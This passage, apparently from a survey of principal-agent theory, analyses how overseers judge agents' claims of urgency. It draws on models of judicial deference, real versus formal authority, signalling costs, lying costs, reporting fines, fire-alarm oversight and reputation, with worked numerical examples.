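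Baker and Kornhauser think this explains why appeal courts ask whether a decision was reasonable, or free of clear error, rather than whether it was right. They give the example of prisoners' petitions against their detention, which trial judges nearly always refuse. In the model, an appeal court would never reverse a refusal but would examine a grant more closely. The 2017 draft contains illustrations like this one but no data on how often courts reverse. Reversals also occur in the model in *The Fact-Law Distinction* (2021), where trial courts find facts strategically because the higher court defers to their findings. They occur even when the trial court knows how likely review is and which rule the higher court prefers.

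### A second case with the same agent

Baker and Kornhauser also let the same agent and overseer meet for a second case. After the first case, the overseer learns whether the final decision was right. If the agent decided wrongly, she suffers a loss if she upheld his decision and no loss if she reversed it, so either way she knows that he was wrong. A conscientious agent in this model never decides wrongly, so a single error proves that the agent is biased. The overseer then narrows the range in which she upholds everything to between 0.25 and 0.75.

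A biased agent therefore has a reason to restrain himself in the first case. When x is close to 0.5, he loses very little by doing what the overseer wants, and he copies the conscientious agent exactly. When x is further from 0.5, he uses a cutoff between his own and hers. This makes his surprising actions slightly more trustworthy, so she can give him more discretion early on and uphold those actions on weaker visible signs than she could if they met only once.

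The abstract of the 2017 draft gives a different reason, that the overseer widens the agent's discretion to find out what kind of agent he is. That reason fits an earlier version of the model better. In *A Theory of Judicial Deference* (Baker and Kornhauser 2015), the overseer commits in advance to a range of discretion and decides every case outside it on the visible facts alone. She learns about the agent only from cases within the range, so a "long leash" at the start has some value as a test. In the 2017 version, she learns as much from reversing him as from upholding him, and the proof that early discretion is wider uses only his restraint.

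The effect is also small. With µ at 0.5, k at 0.1 and both cases equally important, the biased agent would lose only about 0.009 in the second case if exposed. He copies the conscientious agent exactly only when x is between 0.491 and 0.509, and the lower limit of deference falls from 0.207 to about 0.203. If the second case mattered ten times as much, he would copy the conscientious agent when x is between about 0.41 and 0.59. A single future case does very little to restrain him, but an agent who expects a long career under the same overseer has much more to lose.

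The agent also loses a good reputation more easily than he earns one. Where conscientious and biased agents behave alike, a correct decision leaves the overseer's opinion unchanged. A correct decision helps most at the edge of the range of deference, with x at about 0.2, where it raises her belief that he is conscientious from 50 to 58 per cent, whereas one wrong decision lowers that belief to zero. When the visible signs are very weak, good conduct does little to improve his reputation, because fear of reversal already keeps a biased agent from acting in most such cases.

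The assumption that the overseer learns the truth whether she upholds or reverses an action is doubtful in an emergency. If an action destroys the evidence against it, as a demolition can, a biased agent can take it without risking exposure. Real agents also make honest mistakes, so one error should not convince anyone that an agent is biased.

In their 2017 draft, Baker and Kornhauser also state that the overseer does better with one agent for two cases than with a new agent for each, but they leave the proof blank. Their 2019 draft has no second case, and the abstract of their published 2023 version mentions none. That abstract keeps the central result, that an overseer who cannot commit will still leave some decisions entirely to the agent.

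### An agent who always wants more action

The zealot in Baker and Kornhauser's 2019 draft is closer to an official who exaggerates urgency. He wants action when x + y is more than 1 − b, where b is his bias, and the overseer knows how biased he is.

If he acts whenever he wants to, she loses b²/2 from mistakes if she upholds and x²/2 if she reverses, again leaving out the common divisor. She therefore upholds every action when x is at least b, with no upper limit on x this time. She can trust a man who is too fond of action when he decides against it, so she never reverses inaction. When x is below b, she again reverses some actions, and he acts only when y is above 1 − 2x.

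The running example is this model with the visible signs fixed at 0.4 and y equal to the urgency u. The overseer's cutoff is then 0.6, and she upholds everything if the bias is at most 0.4, the same limit as in the cheap-talk calculation. With stronger visible signs, she would tolerate a larger bias.

An overseer choosing between an overconfident agent and a zealot should prefer the overconfident one. Suppose each would disagree with her in a tenth of all cases, and the overconfident agent agrees with her fully when the visible facts are evenly balanced. By the formulas in the 2019 draft, her loss is then about 40 per cent higher with the zealot. The overconfident agent goes wrong mainly where the visible facts are clear, so she can catch him, whereas the zealot is just as biased in the cases where she most needs his information. According to the 2023 abstract, she also prefers an agent who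 gives too much weight to what he alone sees over one who gives it too little.

### When a reversal hurts the agent

In the cheap-talk version of the running example, the overseer refuses every claim from an agent with a bias of 0.5, who wants action whenever u is above 0.1. Now suppose each reversal lowers the agent's utility by 0.1. A refused request does the same if the agent dislikes refusals as much as reversals.

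If his claims are good enough to uphold, she can no longer refuse them all in equilibrium. But if she upheld them all, he would claim urgency whenever it exceeded 0.1. An equilibrium in which he stays silent and she would refuse any claim remains possible, much like babbling. In the equilibrium where he does make claims, they are just good enough to leave her indifferent between upholding and reversing. Their average urgency must be 0.6, so he claims urgency only above 0.2. When urgency is exactly 0.2, a successful claim gains him 0.1 and a reversal costs him 0.1, so she must uphold half of his claims to make him indifferent there.

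This helps the agent but not the overseer. He now gets 0.16 per case on average, after subtracting his losses from reversals. She still gets 0, as she did when she refused everything, because she is indifferent between upholding and reversing each claim. If each reversal reduced his payoff by 0.4, she would uphold 80 per cent of his claims and he would get 0.256. An agent with a large bias can therefore gain from being sensitive to reversal, because it makes his claims believable.

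When the agent's bias is 0.2, the reversal loss has no effect. The overseer upholds every claim anyway, so the agent doesn't risk the loss, and a third of his claims are still exaggerations. A threat of reversal restrains only agents whom the overseer would otherwise stop believing.

The threat of reversal would be more useful to the overseer if she could commit to carrying it out. If she reversed three quarters of the agent's claims at a bias of 0.5, he would claim urgency only when it was above 0.4. The average urgency behind his claims would be 0.7, and she would gain 0.015 per case. But with average urgency that high, she would do better to uphold every claim, and once she started doing so, he would stop being cautious.

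### When a reversal hurts the overseer

An overseer who undoes an action, instead of refusing a request, may have to pay compensation, recall people who have left their homes, or stop work halfway through. Baker and Kornhauser's equations treat an agent who acts the same as one who recommends, because in both cases a reversal replaces his decision with the opposite one. To show what the agent gains by acting first, the equations would need a term for what the overseer loses by reversing him.

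If the agent with a bias of 0.5 acts whenever he wants to, upholding an action loses the overseer 0.05 on average. If reversing it would lose her at least that much, she has no reason to reverse, and he can act as he pleases. Smaller losses from reversing also make her less able to restrain him, as the table shows for an agent who loses 0.1 from each reversal.

| Cost to overseer of reversing | Agent acts when u is above | Share of actions she reverses | Agent's average payoff | Overseer's average payoff |
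|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 38% | 0.22 | −0.017 |
| 0.05 or more | 0.10 | none | 0.405 | −0.045 |

The top row also describes an agent who must ask first, if the overseer loses nothing by refusing him. If he instead acts without permission where she would lose a lot by reversing him, his payoff rises from 0.16 to 0.405, and she goes from breaking even to losing 0.045 per case. His information is no better and he has not persuaded her of anything, so his gain comes only from increasing what she loses by disagreeing.

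If reversing an action reduces the overseer's payoff by c, the largest bias at which she upholds every action rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 2c. When c reaches 0.1, the limit disappears. Even if the agent acts in every case, the average urgency is 0.5, only 0.1 below her cutoff, so she does at least as well by letting every action stand. An agent who can choose how to act therefore has a reason to choose the method that is hardest to undo.

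When reversing an action is easy but incomplete, the agent can gain from acting first even if the overseer reverses him every time. Suppose she can reverse without any added loss, but half of the action's effects, good and bad, remain. She still reverses whenever the average urgency behind his actions is below 0.6, because halving an expected loss is better than bearing all of it. But an agent with a bias of 0.5 who doesn't mind reversals will now act whenever u is above 0.1, because he keeps half of what he wanted. He gains about 0.2 per case and she loses about 0.02.

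At a bias of 0.2, the overseer loses nothing if the agent acts without asking, because she would have upheld every request. If waiting does harm, she also benefits from the time saved. At a bias of 0.5, she would rather make him ask, unless the delay does more harm than the exaggerated actions. An overseer who allows agents to act first therefore needs a fairly good idea of their bias before the emergency, while she can still choose the procedure.

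### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. A superior can keep the right to reverse everything and still control very little, partly because of the high cost of undoing a project, described earlier. Aghion and Tirole give impeachment as a political example. A legislature can take authority back from a president, but the procedure is so burdensome that the legislature will tolerate a lot before using it.

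Their main explanation is ignorance. In their basic model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look alike until someone investigates. At least one is so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. She learns what the projects are worth with probability E and he does so with probability e, and each can raise that chance by working harder. Her favourite project is worth B to her, while his favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only he is informed, she accepts his. Before counting the cost of her effort, she gets

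E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

Suppose that α is 0.6. An uninformed superior knows that her subordinate's proposal is probably not the best one available, but she cannot find the better one, and rejecting his leaves her with nothing. She therefore "rubber-stamps" it, so he has real authority even though she could overrule him at any time.

She may also choose to stay ignorant, because the more she investigates, the more often she overrules him and the less reason he has to look for good projects. As an invented example, suppose his chance of finding one is 1 − E, where E is her chance of being informed. If she never investigates, he always finds a project and she gets 0.6 of B. If she is informed a fifth of the time, she gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.584 of B, so a little supervision leaves her worse off even without counting the time she spends. Similarly, an agent whose work is to notice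 dangers may stop looking for them if his overseer second-guesses him.

A superior's promise to leave her subordinate alone would not solve this, because she would want to intervene whenever she knew better. Aghion and Tirole suggest that having too much to do makes the promise believable, because a superior with many subordinates cannot look closely at each one, and they know it. In their model, the best number of subordinates always overloads her, meaning that one more would lower profits if everyone's effort stayed the same. Aghion and Tirole also suggest, without a formal model, that a patient superior who deals with many subordinates might build a reputation for intervening only in important matters.

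The subordinate may try to protect his real authority by keeping the overseer uninformed. If he shares something that makes her own investigation easier, she is more likely to choose the project herself, so he gains from telling her only if her choice would probably suit him too. When their interests are far apart, a subordinate whom she can overrule tells her less than one whom she cannot. A fire chief who fears that the mayor will stop a demolition has a reason to be vague about which streets are in danger, whether or not he exaggerates how bad the fire is.

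In this model, a superior's ignorance helps her subordinate because his proposal is better for her, on average, than no project. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that their result depends on this. If one of his possible proposals would harm her, she may refuse to approve anything until he gives her evidence that his proposal is not the harmful one. In the running example, an agent who asks first does even worse, because the overseer refuses if she hears no believable claim. If he has already acted and reversing the action would lower her payoff by 0.1, the same ignorance leads her to uphold it.

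Real authority is also hard to measure. An investigator could count how often superiors overrule subordinates, but Aghion and Tirole warn that a subordinate will not propose what he expects his superior to reject. In the running example, the overseer never reverses any of three agents, though they exaggerate at different rates. The unbiased agent never exaggerates. A third of the claims made by an agent with a bias of 0.2 are exaggerations. So are five in nine of the actions taken by an agent with a bias of 0.5 who acts first, when undoing them would reduce the overseer's payoff by 0.05.

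An overseer can learn more from how often an agent acts, if she compares cases that looked alike from outside. In Baker and Kornhauser's single-case model, when x is 0.3, a conscientious agent acts in 30 per cent of cases and a biased one in 50 per cent, and the overseer upholds both every time. She could not tell which of the biased agent's actions were wrong, but the difference in frequency would begin to show over a few dozen such cases.

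## Costs and penalties for claiming urgency

With a bias of 0.5, the agent in the running example gains nothing from claims that cost him nothing to make, because the overseer refuses them all. If the agent dislikes being reversed, some of his claims become believable, but the overseer gains nothing, because the dislike restrains him only while she keeps reversing claims. A cost on every claim, whether or not she upholds it, restrains him even when she upholds them all.

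### A flat cost for each claim

Suppose every claim of urgency costs the agent the same amount, such as an hour of paperwork or a favour owed to the senior officer who signs it. If the overseer upholds every claim, the agent makes one only when the action is worth more to him than the cost. At a bias of 0.5, an action with urgency u is worth u − 0.1 to him, so with a cost of 0.1 he claims urgency only when u is above 0.2. The average urgency behind a claim is then 0.6, just enough for the overseer to uphold it.

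| Cost of a claim | Agent claims urgency above | Overseer's gain per case | Agent's gain per case, after costs | Costs he pays per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (she believes no claim) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

A cost of 0.5, equal to the bias, eliminates exaggeration. The overseer then gets 0.08, as much as if she could see urgency herself, but the agent loses 0.2 per case in costs. Any higher cost would stop the agent from reporting some real emergencies.

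If only the overseer's welfare counts, the best cost for claiming urgency is 0.5. If the agent's gains count equally, a cost of 0.1 is better, because total welfare is 0.32 rather than the 0.16 at a cost of 0.5, although the agent receives all of the 0.32. Unlike the cost of paperwork, a filing fee goes to somebody. If we count the fee as a transfer rather than a loss, total welfare is 0.40 at a fee of 0.1, 0.42 at 0.3 and 0.36 at 0.5.

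A modest cost for claiming urgency benefits an agent whom nobody believes, because it leads the overseer to take his claims seriously. It hurts an agent with a bias of 0.2, whose claims the overseer already upholds every time. A cost of 0.2 would stop him from exaggerating and raise the overseer's gain from 0.06 to 0.08, but it would reduce his own gain from 0.18 to 0.08.

A flat cost does the most damage when the agent has no bias. At a cost of 0.3, he claims urgency only above 0.9 and stays quiet in three quarters of the cases where the overseer wants action, which lowers her payoff from 0.08 to 0.035 per case. An overseer who sets one cost for all agents therefore has to weigh the exaggerations she prevents against the emergencies she won't hear about. She should also be careful about costs that cause delay, such as paperwork, because delay does the most harm in the most urgent cases.

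A costly claim shows how much the agent wants the action, which is not quite the same as how urgent it is. *Who Controls?* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994), a study of how legislators learn from experts, gives the example of an official who pays $100 to make a proposal. A legislator can infer that the change is worth at least $100 to him and is probably large, but it could still be bad. The flat cost works in the running example because the action is worth more to both parties as urgency rises. If the agent wanted the action for its effect on his budget, he would accept the cost just as readily in a calm case.

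### Signals of need

Biologists have studied the same problem in animals that ask relatives for help. In 1991 John Maynard Smith modeled it with the Sir Philip Sidney game, named after the English poet who, according to legend, lay wounded in battle and gave his water to a soldier who needed it more. In the game, one player has the water and the other knows how badly he needs it. The players are related, so each puts some value on the other's survival.

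Suppose, for example, that giving up the water lowers the donor's chance of survival by 0.2. Going without water lowers the other man's chance by 0.8 if he is badly hurt and by 0.3 if he is lightly hurt. Each man values the other's survival half as much as his own. The donor then wants to give water to a badly hurt man, because half of 0.8 is more than 0.2, but not to a lightly hurt one, because half of 0.3 is less than 0.2.

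The man who asks subtracts half of the donor's loss, or 0.1, from his own gain. The water is therefore worth 0.7 to him if he is badly hurt and 0.2 if he is lightly hurt, so he wants it either way. Asking is an honest signal if it lowers his payoff by between 0.2 and 0.7, because he then asks only when badly hurt. If the lightly hurt man lost less than 0.1 by going without, he would not want the water, and asking would be an honest signal even if it involved no loss.

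H. C. J. Godfray, also in 1991, applied this idea to nestlings begging from a parent that can vary how much food it gives. A parent that values all its young equally feeds a chick until one more mouthful would benefit its siblings as much as the chick. The chick values a full sibling only half as much as itself, so it still wants more. For begging to reveal hunger honestly, the extra effort needed to get one more mouthful must harm the chick about half as much as the mouthful benefits it. Hungrier chicks then beg harder because they benefit more from food, even if begging is equally tiring for all.

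Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann objected in 1997 that the losses from such signals can outweigh the gains. In the invented example, suppose that half of those who ask are badly hurt and that the asker loses 0.2 by asking. Compared with no sharing, honest signalling gains the asker 0.25 on average and the donor 0.05. If nobody signalled, the donor would know only that the average need was 0.55. Half of that is more than the 0.2 he loses by giving, so he would hand over the water every time. Both would then be better off, with the asker gaining 0.45 and the donor 0.075.

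In the running example at a bias of 0.5, signalling cannot leave either party worse off than silence, because the overseer bears none of the agent's costs and would refuse if she heard nothing. Signalling can leave a party worse off when she would have upheld anyway or when the costs also fall on her. At a bias of 0.2, signalling costs the agent 0.08 per case and raises the overseer's gain by 0.02. If more than a quarter of that cost comes out of her own budget, she would do better to tolerate his exaggerations. Public bodies are often in this position, since the same taxpayers fund the department that makes the claim and the one that reviews it.

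### Costs that grow with the lie

A flat cost applies to true and false claims alike. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik instead assumes that an agent can claim any level of urgency, at a cost that depends on how far the claim is from the truth. This cost may come from a possible later penalty, the work of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying.

The main example uses the preferences from Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the overseer wants a response equal to the urgency u and the agent wants one larger by b. If the agent claims urgency m, he also loses L × (m − u)², where L measures his aversion to lying.

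Almost every agent inflates his claim, even when the cost of lying is high. If the overseer believed every statement, an agent could overstate slightly and get a response nearer to the one he wants, and the cost of such a small lie would be almost zero. The overseer therefore expects some inflation and subtracts it. An agent who told the truth would then make his case look less urgent than it is, so he has to inflate his claim to convey the true level.

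An agent who wants to distinguish his case from slightly less urgent ones must claim a higher number than the agents with those cases, who are also exaggerating. Claims therefore rise with urgency until they reach 1, the highest possible claim. Above some level of urgency, every agent claims 1, and the overseer cannot tell these cases apart by the number alone. Kartik proves that this happens however high the cost of lying is, as long as an agent with the most urgent case incurs the lowest cost by claiming 1.

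The table applies his formulas to a bias of 0.1, the value used earlier for Crawford and Sobel's model.

| Weight of lying L | Claim when u is 0.2 | Claim when u is 0.5 | Agents claim the maximum when u is above | Overseer's average loss | Agent's average loss, with lying costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cheap talk) | (no fixed meaning) | (no fixed meaning) | (no fixed meaning) | 0.031 | 0.041 |
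| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.004 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.0002 | 0.019 |

When L is 0.25, an overseer who hears a claim of 0.85 responds with 0.5, because she knows which case produces that claim. When she hears 1, she responds with about 0.81, the middle of the range from 0.62 to 1. The agent doesn't deceive her, but he still incurs the penalty for lying. He loses less than under cheap talk, though, because her responses fit the cases better.

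This is closer to how people behave in cheap-talk experiments than Crawford and Sobel's intervals, since subjects tend to add something to the true number. But the overseer needs to know both b and L to subtract the right amount. A claim of 0.85 implies a true value of 0.5 if the agent's L is 0.25, but about 0.75 if it is 1. If she mistakes the more scrupulous agent, whose L is 1, for the other, she will underreact to its claim.

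An agent might try to avoid the cost of lying by being vague, since "at least serious" is true when the case is desperate. Kartik extends the model to allow true but vague statements at no cost. In the equilibrium he describes, the overseer reads a vague claim as the least urgent case it could cover, so the agent gains nothing by saying "at least serious" instead of "serious". She takes silence to mean no urgency. This reading would be unfair to someone who is vague because they don't know more, such as a person reporting from a burning building.

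Lying costs also help when the overseer can only uphold or reverse. In the running example, with a bias of 0.5 and L at 1, suppose she upholds only claims of maximum urgency. An agent makes that claim when u − 0.1 is more than (1 − u)², or when u is above about 0.43. She gains 0.065 per case. A flat cost of 0.33 would produce the same claims, but the agent's average cost would be 0.19 per case, three times the 0.06 he bears in lying costs. Much of the reduction goes to agents with the strongest cases, who barely have to exaggerate. However, every claim she upholds in this equilibrium describes the worst possible emergency, so a reader of her files might wrongly conclude that she accepts claims uncritically.

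### Fines for staying silent

Overseers often penalise agents for failing to report a problem as well as for reporting falsely. Banks, for example, must tell the authorities about transactions that look like money laundering or face fines. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how government agencies use these reports to choose what to investigate. In the model, very large fines lead banks to report transactions that hardly seem suspicious, which makes the reports less useful for deciding where to look.

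Suppose a bank knows the probability that each transaction is criminal, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each report costs $90 in staff time, and the bank pays a fine for each crime it does not report. So it reports a transaction whenever the probability of a crime multiplied by the fine is more than $90. The authorities can investigate 10 of every 100 transactions, and they choose at random among the reported ones.

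| Fine for an unreported crime | Bank reports if the chance of a crime is above | Reports per 100 transactions | Share of reports that are true | Crimes found in 10 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 90% | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| $180 | 50% | 50 | 75% | 7.5 |
| $900 | 10% | 90 | 55% | 5.5 |
| $9,000 | 1% | 99 | 50.5% | 5.05 |

The largest fine makes the reports nearly worthless, because the authorities would find five crimes without any reports by picking transactions at random. A fine below $90 would be useless too, because the bank would never report. If the fine has to stay at $900, a fee of $720 for each report would restore the bank's 90 per cent cutoff.

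The bank wants nothing from the investigation, so it doesn't have the bias in the running example. But the fine gives it a reason to raise weak alarms, just as a safety officer has a reason to raise them if he is punished for every accident he did not predict. He may believe every warning he gives and still give so many that the serious ones are missed. An overseer who is flooded with alarms should therefore look at how she treats people who stay quiet before she concludes that those raising the alarms are trying to deceive her.

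Takáts reports that the empirical evidence is consistent with the model, but a later Italian study suggests a more complicated picture. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at banks that the authorities had inspected with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. More pressure can therefore produce useful alarms as well as useless ones. This does not refute Takáts, whose argument concerns excessive fines. In the invented example, introducing a $100 fine improves the reports, but raising the fine from $180 to $900 makes them worse.

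### Fines for false claims

An overseer can instead fine the agent for exaggerating. In the running example, suppose a later inquiry finds the true urgency with some probability, and the agent pays a fine if it shows that he claimed urgency when u was below 0.6. The expected fine for a false claim is the probability of being caught times the size of the fine. At a bias of 0.5, an expected fine of 0.5 stops all exaggeration. The overseer gets 0.08, the same as with a flat cost of 0.5. The agent gets 0.28, compared with 0.08 under the flat cost, because he makes only true claims and never pays the fine.

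If an inquiry succeeds one time in ten, the fine would have to be 5 to have this effect, which is ten times the most that the agent can gain from exaggerating. In theory, large fines can make up for rare checks, but an official may be unable to pay them and a court may be unwilling to impose them. In many organisations, the overseer can penalise the agent only by no longer believing him. A later section covers how often and when she should check.

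Inquiries are also more likely to miss an exaggeration when the overseer upholds the agent's action, because the action may destroy the evidence that the agent exaggerated. Fines would then fall mostly on agents she had already refused and do little to restrain those she trusts.

So far, the agent has known whether there is an emergency. If he knows only the chance of one, a fine for every false alarm will punish honest mistakes. The agent described earlier thinks a missed emergency does ten times as much harm as a needless response. Without a fine, he raises the alarm when the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 11, which is what the overseer wants. A fine equal to the harm of one needless response raises his cutoff to 1 in 6. If the fine is nine times that harm, he stays silent unless an emergency is more likely than not.

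Fining both missed emergencies and false alarms can correct this. If an agent cares only about fines, and the fine for a missed emergency is ten times the fine for a false alarm, he will raise the alarm when he thinks the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 11, whatever the size of the fines. Larger fines help if he is also biased, because they make his own interest in the action small by comparison. But both mistakes must be detected equally often, or the ratio of his expected fines will differ from the one the overseer chose.

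An overseer can also penalize unreasonable claims and excuse reasonable ones that turn out to be false. The Supreme Court's reasonable-belief test for entering a home without a warrant works roughly this way. It protects officers who make honest mistakes, but it requires a record of what they saw, and they supply much of that record themselves.

### Alarms raised by third parties

An overseer may also hear from people other than the agent, such as neighbours who think a demolition was needless. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguished two ways the United States Congress can oversee government agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators inspect the agencies' work themselves. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they wait for constituents or interest groups to complain. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) explains the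 argument that relying on complaints takes fewer resources than inspecting, and that an agency that expects complaints may behave better from the start. Congress may therefore control agencies even when it seems to do nothing.

The people who complain usually have an interest in the outcome, so the overseer has to decide whether to believe them too. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models this decision. An informant knows whether an agency's proposal is better or worse for a legislator than existing policy, and he tells her that it is better or that it is worse, truthfully or not. With a known probability, someone else then reveals the truth, and the informant is penalized if he lied. The legislator may also spend resources to find out for herself before she accepts or rejects the proposal.

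How much she can learn from him depends on four conditions:

- the informant faces an expected penalty for lying;
- an informed person has taken a costly action that she can observe;
- she and the informant probably want the same outcome;
- somebody may verify what he says.

Except in a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient for the overseer to learn something from the alarm. She learns nothing if all four are missing, and strengthening any one of them never reduces what she can learn.

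A penalty can be useful even if it does not make the informant honest. If he says that a proposal is better than existing policy, the overseer can rule out that it is only slightly worse, because lying about such a proposal would not be worth the risk. The proposal must be either better or much worse. In a numerical example from the companion article, a $10 penalty stops an informant from telling a lie that would gain him $8 but not one that would gain him $13.

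A modest fine first stops the exaggerations that gain the agent least, which may not be the ones that hurt the overseer most. In the running example, it stops the most harmful ones first, because the agent gains most from exaggerating when urgency is just below 0.6, where upholding hurts the overseer least. If the agent's gain instead grows with the overseer's loss, the same fine stops only the minor exaggerations.

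Lupia and McCubbins have the verifier speak before the legislator decides, which is often impossible in an emergency, though a rival who is already present might be able to do it. They suggest that a legislator can create a verifier by encouraging competition between informants with opposed interests, who would each like to expose the other. Boudreau and McCubbins tested competing experts in experiments where people acted as jurors. Contrary to the theoretical prediction, competition alone made the experts truthful enough to improve the jurors' decisions. Adding penalties for lying or a threat of verification further improved both the experts' honesty and the jurors' decisions.

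Informant and overseer will rarely want the same thing when the complaint is about regulation. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that the groups most affected by a regulation usually hold more extreme views than Congress or the agency, which must both balance opposing interests. But Congress generally knows where these groups stand, and has a better idea of what the Sierra Club or the National Coal Association wants from air-quality rules than of what the existing rules achieve. In cheap-talk theory, a known bias is easier to allow for than an unknown one, and a legislator can learn most when such a group speaks against its usual interest. Bawn also notes that an organised group expects to deal with Congress again and has a reputation to protect, whereas an unorganised group may not.

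Informants with extreme views can make themselves useless. Cameron and Gordon describe a model by Deborah Beim, Alexander Hirsch and Jonathan Kastellec in which a lower-court judge dissents to alert a higher court that her colleagues have departed from its doctrine. If her views are too extreme, she dissents over departures too minor for the higher court to want to correct, and it may come to ignore her dissents. The same thing happens to the agent in the running example once his bias passes 0.4.

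Even truthful alarms can mislead an overseer if they come from only one side. Cameron and Gordon explain Canice Prendergast's work on officials who grant benefits with the example of students, who complain about grades that are too low but not about grades that are too high. After a fire, an owner may sue the alcalde for blowing up his house, but neighbours whose houses survived have little reason to come to court and defend the decision. A judge who relied on complaints would hear far more about needless demolitions than useful ones.

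Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, argue that an overseer who acts on fire-alarm signals has lopsided information, so she controls the agency in a lopsided way and its decisions become biased and inconsistent. In *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998) argue that when risks are complicated, crude signals and simple means of control are enough to produce biased regulation. Critics often accuse regulators of overreacting to well-publicised disasters, and blame the public's poor sense of probability instead.

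Officials can also learn to avoid complaints rather than mistakes. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) describes how even public-spirited officials make inefficient decisions to avoid criticism, keeping interest groups quiet and their own errors out of public view. An agent in this position may claim urgency when the people likely to complain want action and play it down when they do not, so his claims depend more on the complaints he expects than on the danger.

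## How past alarms affect belief in the next one

An overseer who cannot fine an agent for exaggerating can still stop believing him. This deters him only if he expects to need her trust again, and it can hurt honest agents who make mistakes. How well it works depends on what she learns after each alarm and on how much the agent could gain from the next one.

### Two cases with the same agent

The running example has only one case, so this section uses a simpler example with two. As in the earlier Bayes' rule example, 20 of every 100 cases are real emergencies. The overseer upholds a claim if she thinks the chance of a real emergency is at least 50%. The agent knows whether each case is a real emergency. An honest agent claims urgency only when it is, while a strategic agent wants action every time. The agent's reputation is the overseer's belief that he is honest. If she upholds his claim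 in the first case, she finds out whether it was true before the second case begins. If he stays silent, she learns nothing more about that case.

A strategic agent has no use for his reputation after the second case, so he claims urgency then whatever he sees. If his reputation at that point is R, the chance that his claim is true is

0.2 / (0.2 × R + 1 − R).

This reaches one half when R is 0.75, so she believes a claim in the second case only if his reputation is at least 0.75.

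Suppose the agent's reputation starts at 0.6. If there were only one case, the overseer would refuse him. But if the second case matters twice as much to him as the first, there is an equilibrium in which she upholds his first claim. In that equilibrium, a strategic agent claims urgency in every real emergency and in half of the quiet cases. The table shows the average outcome for 100 agents, 60 of them honest.

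| What the agent does in the first case | Honest agents | Strategic agents | Reputation afterwards | Overseer's response to a claim in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a true claim | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | refuses |
| Makes a false claim | 0 | 16 | 0 | refuses |
| Stays silent | 48 | 16 | 0.75 | upholds half the time |

This is an equilibrium because neither the agent nor the overseer can gain by choosing differently. In the first case, 20 of the 36 claims are true, so the overseer does better by upholding them. If the agent stays silent in the first case, his reputation is 0.75 and his next claim is as likely to be true as false. She therefore loses nothing on average by upholding half of such claims. If the first case is not urgent, a strategic agent gains 1 by claiming urgency, but she will then refuse him in the second. If he stays silent, he gains nothing now and has an even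 chance of gaining 2 later. Both options are worth 1 on average, so he is willing to exaggerate half the time.

The strategic agent faces the same choice in a real emergency, because a true claim leaves his reputation at 0.6 and the overseer will refuse his next claim. He is therefore also indifferent about whether to claim a real emergency. If action were worth even slightly more to him in a real emergency, he would definitely claim one.

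The overseer has to uphold exactly half of the claims that follow silence. If she upheld more, strategic agents would stay silent in the first case, silence would no longer be a sign of honesty, and she would have no reason to uphold any later claims. If she upheld fewer, strategic agents would always claim urgency in the first case. Then only honest agents would stay silent, and she would want to uphold every claim they made later.

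Higher stakes in the second case do not make the strategic agent more truthful. If the second case mattered four times as much as the first, the overseer would uphold only a quarter of the claims that follow silence, and the agent would still exaggerate in half of the quiet cases.

Suppose the overseer gains 1 by upholding a real emergency and loses 1 by upholding a false one. Over 100 first cases she gains 20 and loses 16, for a net gain of 4. She would net nothing if she met each agent only once. She also gains nothing in the second cases, where she either refuses or breaks even. Here the prospect of a second case helps her only because it restrains the agent in the first.

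### Credibility built and then spent

A strategic agent who starts with a reputation of 0.8 tells the truth in the first case, then claims urgency in the second whatever he sees. The overseer will believe his second claim unless she has caught him in a lie, so a false claim in the first case would gain him 1 but lose him a certain 2. With 100 agents, 80 of them honest, the overseer hears only true claims in the first case and 36 claims in the second, 16 of them false.

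Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies this kind of behaviour in models where one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. People can show they are reliable only through their actions, so they build a reputation by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel also describes when they gain by exploiting that reputation. Morris (2001) explains in *Political Correctness* that Sobel's dishonest adviser wants the opposite of what the decision maker wants. The strategic agent here, however, agrees with the overseer about real emergencies.

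A good record is therefore weaker evidence when the stakes suddenly rise. In the example, the strategic agent would exaggerate at once if the first case mattered more to him than the second. An official who has been truthful about ten small fires may still exaggerate a large one, and an official about to retire has less reason to protect his reputation. Baker and Kornhauser's biased agent also restrains himself in the first of two cases, although the effect is small if both cases matter equally.

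### Exaggerations that pass for bad luck

In the example so far, one false claim proves that the agent is strategic because honest agents never make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose private information is imperfect, and applies it to people who influence asset prices with misleading announcements. Honest announcements sometimes turn out wrong, so the public finds it hard to identify the dishonest ones, and an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

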